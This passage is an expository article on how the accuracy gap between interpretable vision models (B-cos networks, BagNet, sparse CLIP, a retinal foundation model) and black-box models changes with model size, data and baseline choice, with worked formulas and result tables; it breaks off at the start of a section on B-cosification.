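# How the accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box vision models changes with scale

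## The models compared, the kinds of scale and the measure of the gap

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic operations. Training on example images tunes the adjustable numbers in these operations, called parameters. A modern network has tens of millions to several billion parameters, and reading them does not explain why it labeled one photograph a school bus and another an ambulance. A black-box model is a standard network trained without any requirement that people be able to follow its workings.

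An interpretable-by-design model is a network built so that its own computation explains its output. It might compare the throat and wing of a bird in a photograph with stored examples of throats and wings, add up the similarities, and name the species with the highest total, so the similarities are the actual reasons for the answer. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished black box. These methods don't reduce accuracy, because they don't change the model, but some of them explain it through a simpler stand-in and, as *Improving Explanations* (2026) points out, may be less faithful to what the model does.

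Interpretable vision models have usually scored lower than black-box models on the same test. Models and their training datasets have grown enormously, but it is not obvious whether this growth narrows or widens the gap. The answer depends a good deal on which black-box model is used for comparison and how the gap is measured.

### Encoders, features and ImageNet

Most current classifiers have two parts. The image encoder turns the pixels into a feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that summarises the content of the picture, so that two photographs of spaniels end up with similar lists. The second part, usually small, turns the feature vector into a label. Its simplest form is a linear classifier, which holds one weight for each pair of feature and class, multiplies the features by the weights, sums the products for each class and picks the class with the largest sum.

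Training a good encoder takes many images and a lot of computing, so a few organisations train encoders and everyone else reuses them. A foundation encoder is one pretrained on very large data and reused for many tasks. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was trained. CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder whose vectors have the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs (N was 32,768), computes the similarity of every image to every text, and adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities of the N true pairs and lower those of the other N² − N. Google's SigLIP 2 is a later encoder in the same line. Meta's DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025, *DINOv3*) learns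 by self-supervision, from regularities in the images alone.

The standard test of a foundation encoder is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the encoder's features while the encoder's own parameters stay frozen. Fine-tuning, which retrains the whole network for the new task, generally gives higher accuracy. Radford and colleagues preferred the probe because fine-tuning can hide weaknesses in the features, whereas a linear classifier is too inflexible to make up for them. A linear probe is still a black box in the sense used here because, although its weights can be read, they multiply features that have no names.

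CLIP also allows zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled images for the task. The text encoder turns each class name into a vector, and CLIP assigns the image the name whose vector is closest to the image's own. Radford and colleagues observe that this is also a linear classifier, with weights that come from the text encoder instead of labelled examples. Accuracy depends on the wording of the text. Writing "A photo of a" before the class name raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5. A one-point difference between two models' zero-shot accuracies therefore means little unless both used the same templates.

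Most of the comparisons that follow use ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest that made it the field's standard benchmark. The usual version has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million labelled training images and 50,000 validation images. Accuracy is the percentage of validation images that a model labels correctly. CLIP reached 76.2% zero-shot and 85.4% with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on all the labels. Four years later, the strongest frozen encoders in Siméoni and colleagues' comparison scored between 88% and 90% with a linear probe.

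### Where an interpretability constraint can sit

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, particular to its domain, that make it or its predictions easier for people to understand. In their general formula, training looks for the model f that minimises

average loss(f) + C × interpretability penalty(f), subject to an interpretability constraint on f.

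The loss measures mistakes on the training data, and C sets how much of that loss the designer will accept in return for a more readable model. The appropriate penalty varies by domain. A model that uses only five columns from a table of medical records is easy to read, but using only five pixels would not make an image classifier interpretable.

In a vision model, the interpretability constraint can apply to every layer, to the feature layer, or only to the final classifier. B-cos networks constrain every layer by rewarding alignment between weights and input, so the constraint shapes the whole of training. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) constrain the feature layer. They trained a CLIP model whose feature vector is very long and almost entirely zeros for any one image, hoping that each active entry would stand for something a person can name. Prototype classifiers,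 which compare image regions with learned reference parts, and concept bottleneck models, which score named concepts before choosing a class, usually leave the encoder alone and constrain what comes after it. This makes them easy to build on any new foundation encoder, but they explain only how the model gets from features to a class, and how the encoder turns pixels into features remains as opaque as before.

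### Whether a constraint has to cost accuracy

Rudin (2018; journal version 2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Much of the argument concerns tables of meaningful variables, such as criminal records or credit histories, where simple and complex models tend to score about the same. For images, Rudin claimed only that "some forms of interpretability" can be built into a network without loss of accuracy. The evidence was a set of prototype networks that Rudin described as "approximately as accurate" as the black boxes from which they derived. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues went further, calling the choice between interpretability and accuracy a false dichotomy in general, even for deep networks on "the most challenging of benchmark datasets". The six vision papers they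 cite to support the claim about deep networks date from 2018 to 2020, before CLIP.

Rudin also offered a reason to expect accurate interpretable models to exist. The Rashomon set for a dataset is the collection of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. Finite data cannot distinguish sharply between models, so this set is often large, and a large and varied set probably includes an interpretable model. The argument weakens as the amount of labelled data grows, because more data better separate good models from slightly worse ones, which shrinks the set.

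In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) took the older, opposing view that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods and that simple, readable functions are not the best predictors. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, described what seemed to be "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. They illustrated it with a graph, which they called notional, of methods falling along a slope from accurate to explainable. Rudin had already criticised an earlier version of the graph for having no units on its axes and no data behind it, and asked whether anyone would think it fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Rudin and colleagues do accept the narrower point that sparsity, meaning a model with few active parts, almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, particularly in extremely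 small models.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, showed how both sides can be right. Let H be the set of all models that a training procedure could choose from, and H_I the subset that people judge interpretable. Write R*(H) for the lowest error rate that any model in H achieves on new data. Because H_I lies inside H, the best interpretable model cannot beat the best model overall:

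R*(H) ≤ R*(H_I).

Training, however, selects the model that looks best on a limited sample, rather than the best model in the set. The error of the selected model is R* plus an estimation error, the extra mistakes that come from fitting accidents of the sample. A smaller set of candidates leaves less room for such mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that R* is 10% for the full set and 11% for the interpretable subset. With few labels, the estimation errors might be 6 and 3 points, giving the interpretable model a lower total error, 14% against 16%. With plentiful labels, they might shrink to 0.5 and 0.3 points, giving the black box the lower error, 10.5% against 11.3%. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) similarly argues that, in practice, a trade-off arises only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one, so that choosing an interpretable model means losing some accuracy.

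Dziugaite and colleagues call their model simplified, and it covers only a basic form of learning with two classes. It suggests why adding labels might reveal a loss of accuracy from interpretability that was hidden when labels were scarce. It does not indicate whether adding parameters would do the same, because a larger network enlarges both H and H_I, and the inequality does not determine which of the two best error rates falls faster. Dziugaite and colleagues and Rudin agree that constrained training can also be computationally harder, so an interpretable model may fall short of the best in its class simply because the search stopped too soon.

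The most direct measurements of how the trade-off changes with size come from language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could do each of a set of simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. These parts were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse network than in a dense one that predicted code equally well. Making the weights sparser at a fixed size hurt prediction, but widening the network while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both prediction and readability. Scale therefore eased the trade-off, though Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.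 The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists that limit as a challenge.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports more than 15,000 human judgements on the features of six vision transformers, the network type behind most foundation encoders. People found the foundation models harder to interpret than supervised networks of the same size. Interpretability did not correlate with accuracy on any benchmark examined, though six models is a small sample for detecting a correlation. None of the comparisons added an interpretability constraint to an otherwise identical model, so they do not measure how much such a constraint reduces accuracy.

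### Three things that grow

"Scale" covers several quantities, and an interpretable model may respond differently to each.

Parameter count is the easiest kind of scale to compare. The DINOv3 family runs from 21 million to 6.7 billion parameters. On a version of ImageNet with revised labels, linear probes on its features score 87.0% at 21 million parameters, 89.3% at 86 million, 90.2% at 300 million and 90.4% at 6.7 billion. Nearly all of the gain comes between 21 million and 300 million. The models also differ in how they were trained. Siméoni and colleagues trained only the largest directly on the image collection and taught the smaller ones to imitate it. A 21-million-parameter encoder trained alone would probably do worse, so a curve of accuracy gaps along this family shows the effect of size when a very large teacher is available.

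Pretraining data is what an encoder learns from before it is applied to a particular task. CLIP trained on 400 million image-text pairs, while SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder trained on more than 40 billion, according to Siméoni and colleagues. For encoders with about 300 million parameters, they report zero-shot ImageNet accuracies of 76.6% for CLIP, 83.1% for SigLIP 2 and 83.5% for Perception Encoder. Training methods improved along with the data, so the gain of about seven points cannot all be attributed to data.

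The amount of labelled data for the task can still vary after the encoder is trained. It ranges from none, in zero-shot classification, through a few images per class, to ImageNet's full 1.28 million images. On ImageNet, CLIP's zero-shot classifier matched a linear classifier trained on 16 labelled images per class (16,000 in total), and training on the full set raised accuracy by 9.2 points. An interpretable classifier built on CLIP uses the same labels, but may need more or fewer of them than a linear probe to reach its highest accuracy.

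Published models seldom differ in only one of these quantities. A newer encoder is often larger, trained on more data and trained with a better method. When an accuracy gap differs between CLIP and DINOv3, any of these differences could be the cause.

### The accuracy gap and the relative excess error

The accuracy gap is black-box accuracy minus interpretable accuracy on the same test, in percentage points:

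accuracy gap = A_B − A_I.

It is negative when the interpretable model leads. The relative excess error divides the gap by the black box's error rate:

relative excess error = (A_B − A_I) / (100 − A_B).

The accuracy gap in percentage points can shrink while the relative excess error, which is the gap divided by the black box's error rate, grows. In an invented example, a small black box scores 80% and a small interpretable model 78%, while their large successors score 95% and 94%. The gap halves, from 2 points to 1. But the black box's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, so the relative excess error doubles, from 2/20 = 10% to 1/5 = 20%.

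The accuracy gap is the right measure for someone who will deploy the model and must deal with its extra mistakes. But the gap alone is a misleading measure of whether scale favours interpretable models, because it shrinks almost automatically as error rates fall. If an interpretable model always made 10% more mistakes than its black-box counterpart, the gap would be 2 points when the black box errs on 20% of images and half a point when it errs on 5%, even though the interpretable method had not improved relative to the black box. Radford and colleagues found that the average zero-shot error of their five ResNet CLIP models fell along a straight line when plotted against computing power on logarithmic axes. On such a plot, a model that always made 10% more mistakes than another would have a parallel line. Interpretable models gain more from scale than black boxes only if their line is steeper.

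Relative excess error can also mislead, because some ImageNet errors are not really errors. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) noted that ImageNet pictures often contain objects from several classes, so even a person would struggle to approach a perfect score. If 3 of the 5 points of error in the invented case came from bad or ambiguous labels that both models miss, the true errors would be 2% and 3%, and the relative excess error would be 50% instead of 20%. Label noise can also create a difference where there is none. With linear probes, DINOv3 scores 88.4% on the ordinary validation set and Perception Encoder scores 89.3%, which gives DINOv3 a relative excess error of 8.4%. With revised labels, both score 90.4%. Both models are black boxes, so an interpretability constraint can't explain the difference on the ordinary labels. If an interpretable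 model trails by 0.9 points on those labels, the gap could likewise come from the labels themselves.

### The choice of black box

An accuracy gap needs a black box to subtract from, and three candidates are in common use.

An interpretable model's accuracy can be compared with that of three kinds of black box. The first has the same backbone, meaning it is built on the same pretrained encoder. Everything else is equal, so this matched-backbone comparison isolates the effect of the interpretability constraint on accuracy. The second has the same training budget, meaning the same computing time and data. The third is the best model available, which is what a buyer with no interest in explanations would choose.

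For a classifier that sits on a frozen encoder, the first two are nearly the same, because both models share the encoder and it uses almost all the computing. They differ more when the constraint applies to the encoder itself. Gao and colleagues describe their weight-sparse networks as extremely inefficient to train and run, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that such training still takes substantially more computing than ordinary training. A sparse network that matches a dense one in accuracy may therefore be far less accurate than a dense network trained with the same amount of computing.

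The following invented figures follow one interpretable method across two generations of encoders. Its accuracy rises from 77% to 84%.

| Black box used as baseline | Its accuracy, earlier → later | Accuracy gap, earlier → later | Relative excess error, earlier → later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 80% → 85% | 3 → 1 points | 15% → 7% |
| Same training budget | 81% → 87% | 4 → 3 points | 21% → 23% |
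| Best model available | 82% → 90% | 5 → 6 points | 28% → 60% |

A paper could truthfully report any one of these rows, but they support different conclusions. The method has nearly closed the gap with its own backbone. It has fallen further behind the best available model, which improved faster than the encoder the method happens to use. In the middle row, the gap narrows but the relative excess error rises slightly, so whether the method is catching up depends on the measure.

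Real figures vary in the same way. Qin and colleagues' sparse CLIP model scores 77.1% on ImageNet zero-shot, and their dense baseline with the same encoder architecture scores 78.0%, a gap of 0.9 points and a relative excess error of 4%. The original CLIP scores 76.6% in Siméoni and colleagues' table, half a point below the sparse model, so the gap against that baseline is negative. Perception Encoder, the best encoder of similar size in the table, scores 83.5%, which makes the gap 6.4 points and the relative excess error 39%. Only the first comparison is much use for measuring how sparsity affects accuracy. The last mostly reflects Perception Encoder's enormous training set, and a sparse model trained on that data might well do better. Still, a user who chooses the sparse model over Perception Encoder today gives up 6.4 points of accuracy on this benchmark.

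### How small a gap can a test detect?

An accuracy is an estimate from a finite set of images, and another set drawn in the same way would give a slightly different figure. If a model labels a share p of all possible images correctly, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n images is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, as *Exploring the Vision Processing Unit as Co-processor for Inference* (2018) reports for the 2012 edition. For an accuracy near 87%, the standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 50,000) = 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors, or 0.3 points, of the true accuracy.

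A gap is the difference between two accuracies, each with its own standard error. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of 50,000 images, the standard errors would combine to √2 × 0.15, about 0.21 points, and a gap would have to exceed roughly 0.4 points before one could rule out chance. Standard errors are much larger on smaller benchmarks. The Oxford-IIIT Pets dataset of cat and dog breeds has 3,669 test images, so a single model with 93% accuracy has a standard error of 0.42 points.

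In practice both models label the same images, and this helps considerably. Some photographs are easy and both models get them right; others are blurred or mislabelled and both get them wrong. Neither group contributes anything to the difference. Let b be the share of images that only the black box labels correctly, and c the share that only the interpretable model labels correctly. The gap is b − c, and its standard error is

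√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

Suppose the black box scores 87.0% and the interpretable model 86.8% on 50,000 images, with b = 1.1% and c = 0.9%. Then only the black box is right on 550 images, and only the interpretable model is right on 450. The standard error of the gap is 0.063 points, so the 0.2-point gap is more than three standard errors from zero. In the unpaired calculation, it is less than one standard error from zero. Pairing helps more when the models share more of their mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, b + c would be about 22.8% and the paired formula would give a standard error of 0.21 points, the same as the unpaired formula. Two classifiers on one frozen encoder use identical features and are likely to fail on many of the same images, so matched-backbone comparisons stand to gain the most. The paired calculation requires a record of which images each model got right. Readers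 who have only the two published accuracies cannot recover b and c, and have to use the larger, unpaired standard error.

These formulas don't account for differences in procedure. Radford and colleagues report 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for their best CLIP model, while Siméoni and colleagues list 76.6% for what appears to be the same model. Both results use the same test images, so the 0.4-point difference presumably comes from prompts, image processing or similar details. A gap calculated from accuracies in two different papers has this uncertainty in addition to the sampling error.

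Training also adds variation, because two runs of the same procedure from different random starting points produce slightly different models. Radford and colleagues saw uneven progress on individual datasets as their models grew, and could not tell whether differences between runs caused this. Repeating each run several times would settle the question, but training their largest ResNet just once took 18 days on 592 GPUs.

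## Constraining every layer and training from scratch

A B-cos network has an interpretability constraint in every layer, so its explanations cover the whole path from pixels to class score. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced the design in *B-cos Networks* (2022). A later journal paper, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023), gives the fullest accuracy results, for B-cos versions of well-known networks trained from random starting weights. The work is now mainly of historical interest because all of its ImageNet models learned from ImageNet alone, without a foundation encoder. But it compares interpretable and standard networks at many sizes, which few later papers do.

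### The B-cos transform

An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each number in its input x by a weight and adds up the products. In geometric terms, its output is

wᵀx = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w),

where ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the weight and input vectors. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A neuron can therefore give a large output either because its weights resemble the input or because its weights are simply large. In the second case, a picture of the weights tells a person very little.

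The B-cos transform rescales the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and raises the size of the cosine to a power B:

B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, ŵ)|^B × sign(cos(x, ŵ)).

The sign of a number is the number divided by its absolute value, so the last two factors equal cos(x, ŵ) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1). And because ŵ has length 1, ‖x‖ cos(x, ŵ) is just the ordinary product ŵᵀx. This gives

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1).

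A B-cos unit is thus an ordinary neuron with unit-length weights and an extra factor that shrinks its output when the weights and the input point in different directions. This factor disappears at B = 1. At any B, the output cannot exceed ‖x‖, and it equals ‖x‖ only when the weights and input line up exactly. Training rewards a high score for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in images of that class. A larger B strengthens this effect.

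In a two-dimensional example, the input x = (3, 4) has length 5, and the first layer has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosines between these weights and x are 0.6 and 0.8. The second layer has one unit with weights (0.6, 0.8), and it takes the first layer's two outputs as its input.

| Step | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First unit, layer 1 | 3 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 |
| Second unit, layer 1 | 4 | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 |
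| Product in layer 2 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 | 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 3.64 |
| Cosine in layer 2 | 1 | 0.991 |
| Output | 5 | 3.64 × 0.991 = 3.61 |
| Overall weights on x | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.357, 0.635) |

Multiplying the factors along each path gives the last row. With B = 2, the first input is multiplied by 0.6 in layer 1 and by 0.6 × 0.991 in layer 2, for an overall weight of 0.357. The first input contributes 0.357 × 3 = 1.07 and the second contributes 0.635 × 4 = 2.54, which add up to the full output of 3.61.

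If the input changes to (4, 3), the overall weights stay at (0.6, 0.8) when B = 1, but become (0.439, 0.439) when B = 2, which gives an output of 3.07. Stacking layers at B = 1 adds no expressive power, because a chain of fixed linear maps equals one fixed linear map. When B is above 1, the map changes with the input, so the network can represent complicated functions without the separate non-linear steps that standard networks need.

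### One map for the whole network

The same multiplication works at any depth. For layer j with input a_j, let Ŵ_j be the matrix whose rows are the unit-length weights. Scaling each row by its own factor |cos|^(B−1) gives a matrix W̃_j(a_j), and the layer's output is W̃_j(a_j) a_j. Chaining L layers gives

y(x) = W̃_L(a_L) ⋯ W̃_2(a_2) W̃_1(x) x = W(x) x.

Each class has one row in W(x). Multiplying that row by the image, entry by entry, gives each pixel's contribution to the class score, and the contributions sum exactly to that score. The row can also be drawn as a colour picture, which often resembles the object.

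Biases, the learned constants that standard layers add to each output, would make this accounting incomplete. The full network would compute W(x)x + b(x), and b(x) can't be attributed to any pixel. When Böhle and colleagues left biases in small B-cos networks, the bias term explained most of the difference between the two top-scoring classes in some networks. They therefore removed all biases from their convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. They also removed the added constants from normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values to keep training stable. These layers can still rescale values, because dividing by a number that depends on the input only changes W(x).

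Vision transformers cut the image into patches and use attention to form weighted sums of them. The weights depend on the input, so attention already has the form W(x)x. But transformers also add a learned code for each patch's position, which does not come from the pixels. The accounting is therefore exact for the convolutional networks but slightly incomplete for the transformers. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the position codes did not harm interpretability in their tests.

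An exact explanation can still be unhelpful. Some B-cos networks learned to use the image borders to raise the score of every class, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong ones. W(x) correctly highlighted the borders, which told people little about the object. Changing the training targets fixed this. *How to Probe* (2025) describes a similar problem with the most common classification loss, which depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes no prediction, but it can completely change the explanation. In one example, two equivalent classifiers scored 65.7% and 11.9% on a test of whether explanations highlight the right object. B-cos networks train with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so adding a shared vector would change the loss.

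The exponent B also affects accuracy. Böhle and colleagues trained the same network with values of B from 1 to 2.5 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Accuracy was 93.5% at B = 1, peaked at 93.8% at B = 1.25, and fell to 93.2% at B = 2 and 92.4% at B = 2.5. The explanations located objects more accurately as B rose. They used B = 2 for most of their other networks.

### The gap at each size on ImageNet

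The vision transformers give the cleanest comparison, because Böhle and colleagues trained both the B-cos and standard versions themselves for 90 epochs (passes through the training set). The Tiny, Small, Base and Large models have roughly 6, 22, 86 and 300 million parameters. Models with a "convolutional stem" process the image with four convolutional layers before the transformer. In both tables below, the standard accuracy is the B-cos accuracy plus the reported difference.

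| Vision transformer | B-cos | Standard | Accuracy gap (points) | Relative excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 60.0% | 70.3% | 10.3 | 35% |
| Small | 69.2% | 74.4% | 5.2 | 20% |
| Base | 74.4% | 75.3% | 0.9 | 4% |
| Large | 75.1% | 75.8% | 0.7 | 3% |
| Tiny, convolutional stem | 67.3% | 72.6% | 5.3 | 19% |
| Small, convolutional stem | 74.5% | 75.7% | 1.2 | 5% |
| Base, convolutional stem | 77.1% | 76.8% | −0.3 | −1% |
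| Large, convolutional stem | 77.8% | 77.9% | 0.1 | <1% |

The gap shrinks sharply with size in both families. The relative excess error does too, so falling error rates alone don't explain the narrowing. Almost all of the narrowing happens between Tiny and Base. The Base model with a convolutional stem leads by 0.3 points, which is too small to count as a real advantage because the unpaired standard error of a difference at this accuracy is about 0.27 points.

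The convolutional networks follow no such pattern. Here the standard accuracies come from published models instead of matched training runs.

| Convolutional network | B-cos | Standard | Accuracy gap (points) | Relative excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard training, 90–100 epochs** | | | | |
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 70.4% | 1.4 | 5% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.7% | 69.8% | 1.1 | 4% |
| ResNet-34 | 72.1% | 73.3% | 1.2 | 4% |
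| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 76.1% | 0.2 | 1% |
| ResNet-101 | 76.3% | 77.4% | 1.1 | 5% |
| ResNet-152 | 76.6% | 78.3% | 1.7 | 8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6% | 74.4% | 0.8 | 3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 76.6% | 77.1% | 0.5 | 2% |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.0% | 75.6% | 0.6 | 2% |
| DenseNet-201 | 75.6% | 76.9% | 1.3 | 6% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.6% | 77.6% | 2.0 | 9% |
| **Long training, 600 epochs** | | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 80.9% | 1.4 | 7% |
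| ResNet-152 | 80.2% | 82.3% | 2.1 | 12% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5% | 82.5% | 5.0 | 29% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 79.7% | 84.1% | 4.4 | 28% |

Across ResNets from 18 to 152 layers deep, the gap varies between 0.2 and 1.7 points with no steady trend, though the deepest network has the largest gap. ConvNeXt, a more modern design, has a gap of 4 to 5 points at both sizes. Böhle and colleagues point out that ConvNeXt's training procedure had been carefully tuned for the standard version, and they expect B-cos networks to improve with similar tuning.

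They also trained standard networks without biases, and the gap then vanished or reversed for every network except VGG-11 (0.6 points) and ResNet-34 (0.1 points). The B-cos ResNet-101, for example, beat the standard bias-free version by 6.2 points. This suggests that much of the lost accuracy comes from removing biases. But someone choosing a black box has no reason to remove them, so the relevant accuracy gap is the one with ordinary networks.

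The explanations did not get worse as accuracy rose. To test them, Böhle and colleagues arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured the share of positive evidence for each class that fell on the correct image. On grids of nine, B-cos explanations scored 86% to 93% for the convolutional networks with standard training. Integrated Gradients, a common post-hoc method, scored 21% to 27% on the standard versions of the same networks. On an easier grid of four, transformers with a convolutional stem scored about 87% at every size, and those without one scored 70% to 75%.

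### How strong were the standard transformers?

The shrinking gap among transformers depends on a weak baseline. The standard Large model scored only 0.5 points higher than Base, which suggests that training for 90 epochs on ImageNet made little use of its extra parameters. *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k* (Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov, 2022), the source of the training procedure, reported just over 76% accuracy after 90 epochs and 80% after 300.

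The comparison changes considerably with better-trained baselines. *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) gives accuracies of 72.7%, 79.7%, 82.2% and 83.0% for standard transformers of the same four sizes, after 300 epochs on ImageNet. The B-cos models without a convolutional stem trail these by 12.7, 10.5, 7.8 and 7.9 points. The gap still shrinks, but the relative excess error shows no clear trend, at 47%, 52%, 44% and 46%. *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) reports 85.2% for a still larger standard transformer trained only on ImageNet.

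This comparison is unfair to the B-cos models, which had less training. They would probably have improved with more training, as the B-cos ResNets did. But the standard ResNets improved even more, so the gap grew from 0.2 to 1.4 points for ResNet-50 and from 1.7 to 2.1 for ResNet-152. The results suggest that larger B-cos transformers caught up with standard transformers under one short training procedure, but do not establish that they would catch up with well-trained standard transformers.

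### BagNet: adding up evidence from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) uses a different constraint in BagNet, a ResNet-50 modified so that each final feature depends on only a small square patch of the image. A linear classifier scores every patch for every class, and the image's score is the average over patches. Anyone can see how much each patch contributed, but the calculation within a patch remains opaque.

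With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring classes. With 17 × 17 patches, it matched the 80.5% of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. VGG-16 scored 90.1%, 2.5 points more than BagNet with the larger patches. The standard ResNet-50, BagNet's black-box counterpart, is more accurate than VGG-16, so the gap between the two counterparts is larger than 2.5 points. Brendel and Bethge varied the patch size but not the network size, so their results cannot show how the gap changes with scale.

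The patch scores showed that BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it. The constraint also prevents the model from using how parts fit together, so an image of five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than an image of a whole bicycle.

### Large-scale pretraining on retinal images

*Towards Interpretable Foundation Models for Retinal Fundus Images* (Mensah, Roa and colleagues, 2026) combined BagNet with self-supervised pretraining on a much larger scale. Its model, Dual-IFM, learned from 802,360 unlabelled retinal photographs from three collections. The model learned to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photograph and different features to different photographs. It also learned to place each image on a two-dimensional map, so that doctors can see how it groups a whole dataset.

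The main black-box baseline was RETFound, a widely used retinal foundation model with 303 million parameters to Dual-IFM's 18.3 million. Both were measured by AUROC, which for a two-class test is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On held-out images from the pretraining collections, the fine-tuned Dual-IFM scored 0.822 for diabetic retinopathy and 0.928 for age-related macular degeneration, while RETFound scored 0.767 and 0.912. The retinopathy scores varied by about 0.05 between repeated data splits, so Dual-IFM's lead on that disease is uncertain.

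Mensah and colleagues also tested both models on seven datasets from outside the pretraining collections.

| Dataset | Dual-IFM, linear probe | RETFound, linear probe | Dual-IFM, fine-tuned | RETFound, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS (diabetic retinopathy) | 0.926 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.940 |
| DeepDRiD (diabetic retinopathy) | 0.856 | 0.887 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| IDRiD (diabetic retinopathy) | 0.718 | 0.668 | 0.799 | 0.764 |
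| Messidor-2 (diabetic retinopathy) | 0.868 | 0.797 | 0.862 | 0.845 |
| Glaucoma fundus (glaucoma) | 0.897 | 0.913 | 0.924 | 0.947 |
| PAPILA (glaucoma) | 0.729 | 0.577 | 0.648 | 0.689 |
| FIVES (several diseases) | 0.928 | 0.837 | 0.881 | 0.936 |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.799 | 0.851 | 0.861 |

Dual-IFM led on five of the seven datasets with a linear probe on frozen features. After fine-tuning, RETFound led on four and had a slightly higher average. Overall, the interpretable Dual-IFM roughly matched RETFound, a black-box model about 16 times its size.

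Pretraining on retinal images probably accounts for some of Dual-IFM's accuracy. A BagNet with ordinary ImageNet weights did worse than Dual-IFM on five of the seven linear probes. A BagNet pretrained on the same retinal photographs with a standard method, SimCLR, did about as well as Dual-IFM, so adding the two-dimensional map did not lower accuracy much. But all three BagNets had the same patch constraint, and RETFound differs from them in architecture and pretraining as well as size. Without a standard network pretrained on the same photographs, the study cannot isolate how much the constraint lowers accuracy. Retinal disease is also a favourable case for BagNet, because many of its signs are small, local lesions. Recognising everyday objects depends more on how their parts are arranged.

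### Why training from scratch stops at foundation scale

Pretraining Dual-IFM took five days and 11 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or about 1,050 GPU-hours. Siméoni and colleagues report that one pretraining run of the largest DINOv3 model took 61,440 GPU-hours on the same kind of chip, which is nearly 60 times as much. They estimate that the whole DINOv3 project used about 9 million GPU-hours, or almost 150 such runs.

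The project total may be the better guide to the cost of an interpretable equivalent, because a constrained network cannot simply reuse a training procedure tuned for a standard one, as ConvNeXt's large gap suggests. Böhle and colleagues' largest transformers also diverged early in training, and needed the learning rate to rise gradually over a warm-up period five times as long as in the original procedure. Making such adjustments to models with billions of parameters would be expensive, and each new generation of encoders would need them again.

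*B-cosification* (Arya, Rao et al., 2024) calls training B-cos networks from scratch "increasingly infeasible" and notes that training a large foundation model can cost millions of dollars. Training from scratch also takes far more data than converting a trained model. SigLIP 2 was trained on about 10 billion images, whereas *Align Once to Explain* (Maser, Gairola et al., 2026) needed only about 3 million to convert the finished encoder into a B-cos network.

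## Converting pretrained encoders into interpretable ones

Researchers can convert a pretrained encoder into an interpretable one instead of training from scratch. They change its layers so that the whole network reduces to one map W(x), then train it briefly to recover the lost accuracy. The new network keeps most of what the original learned from millions or billions of images. Arya and colleagues' version, B-cosification, worked well on convolutional networks but poorly on the transformers behind current foundation encoders. Maser and colleagues then developed ALOE ("ALign Once to Explain"), which recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, and tested it at several model sizes.

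### B-cosification

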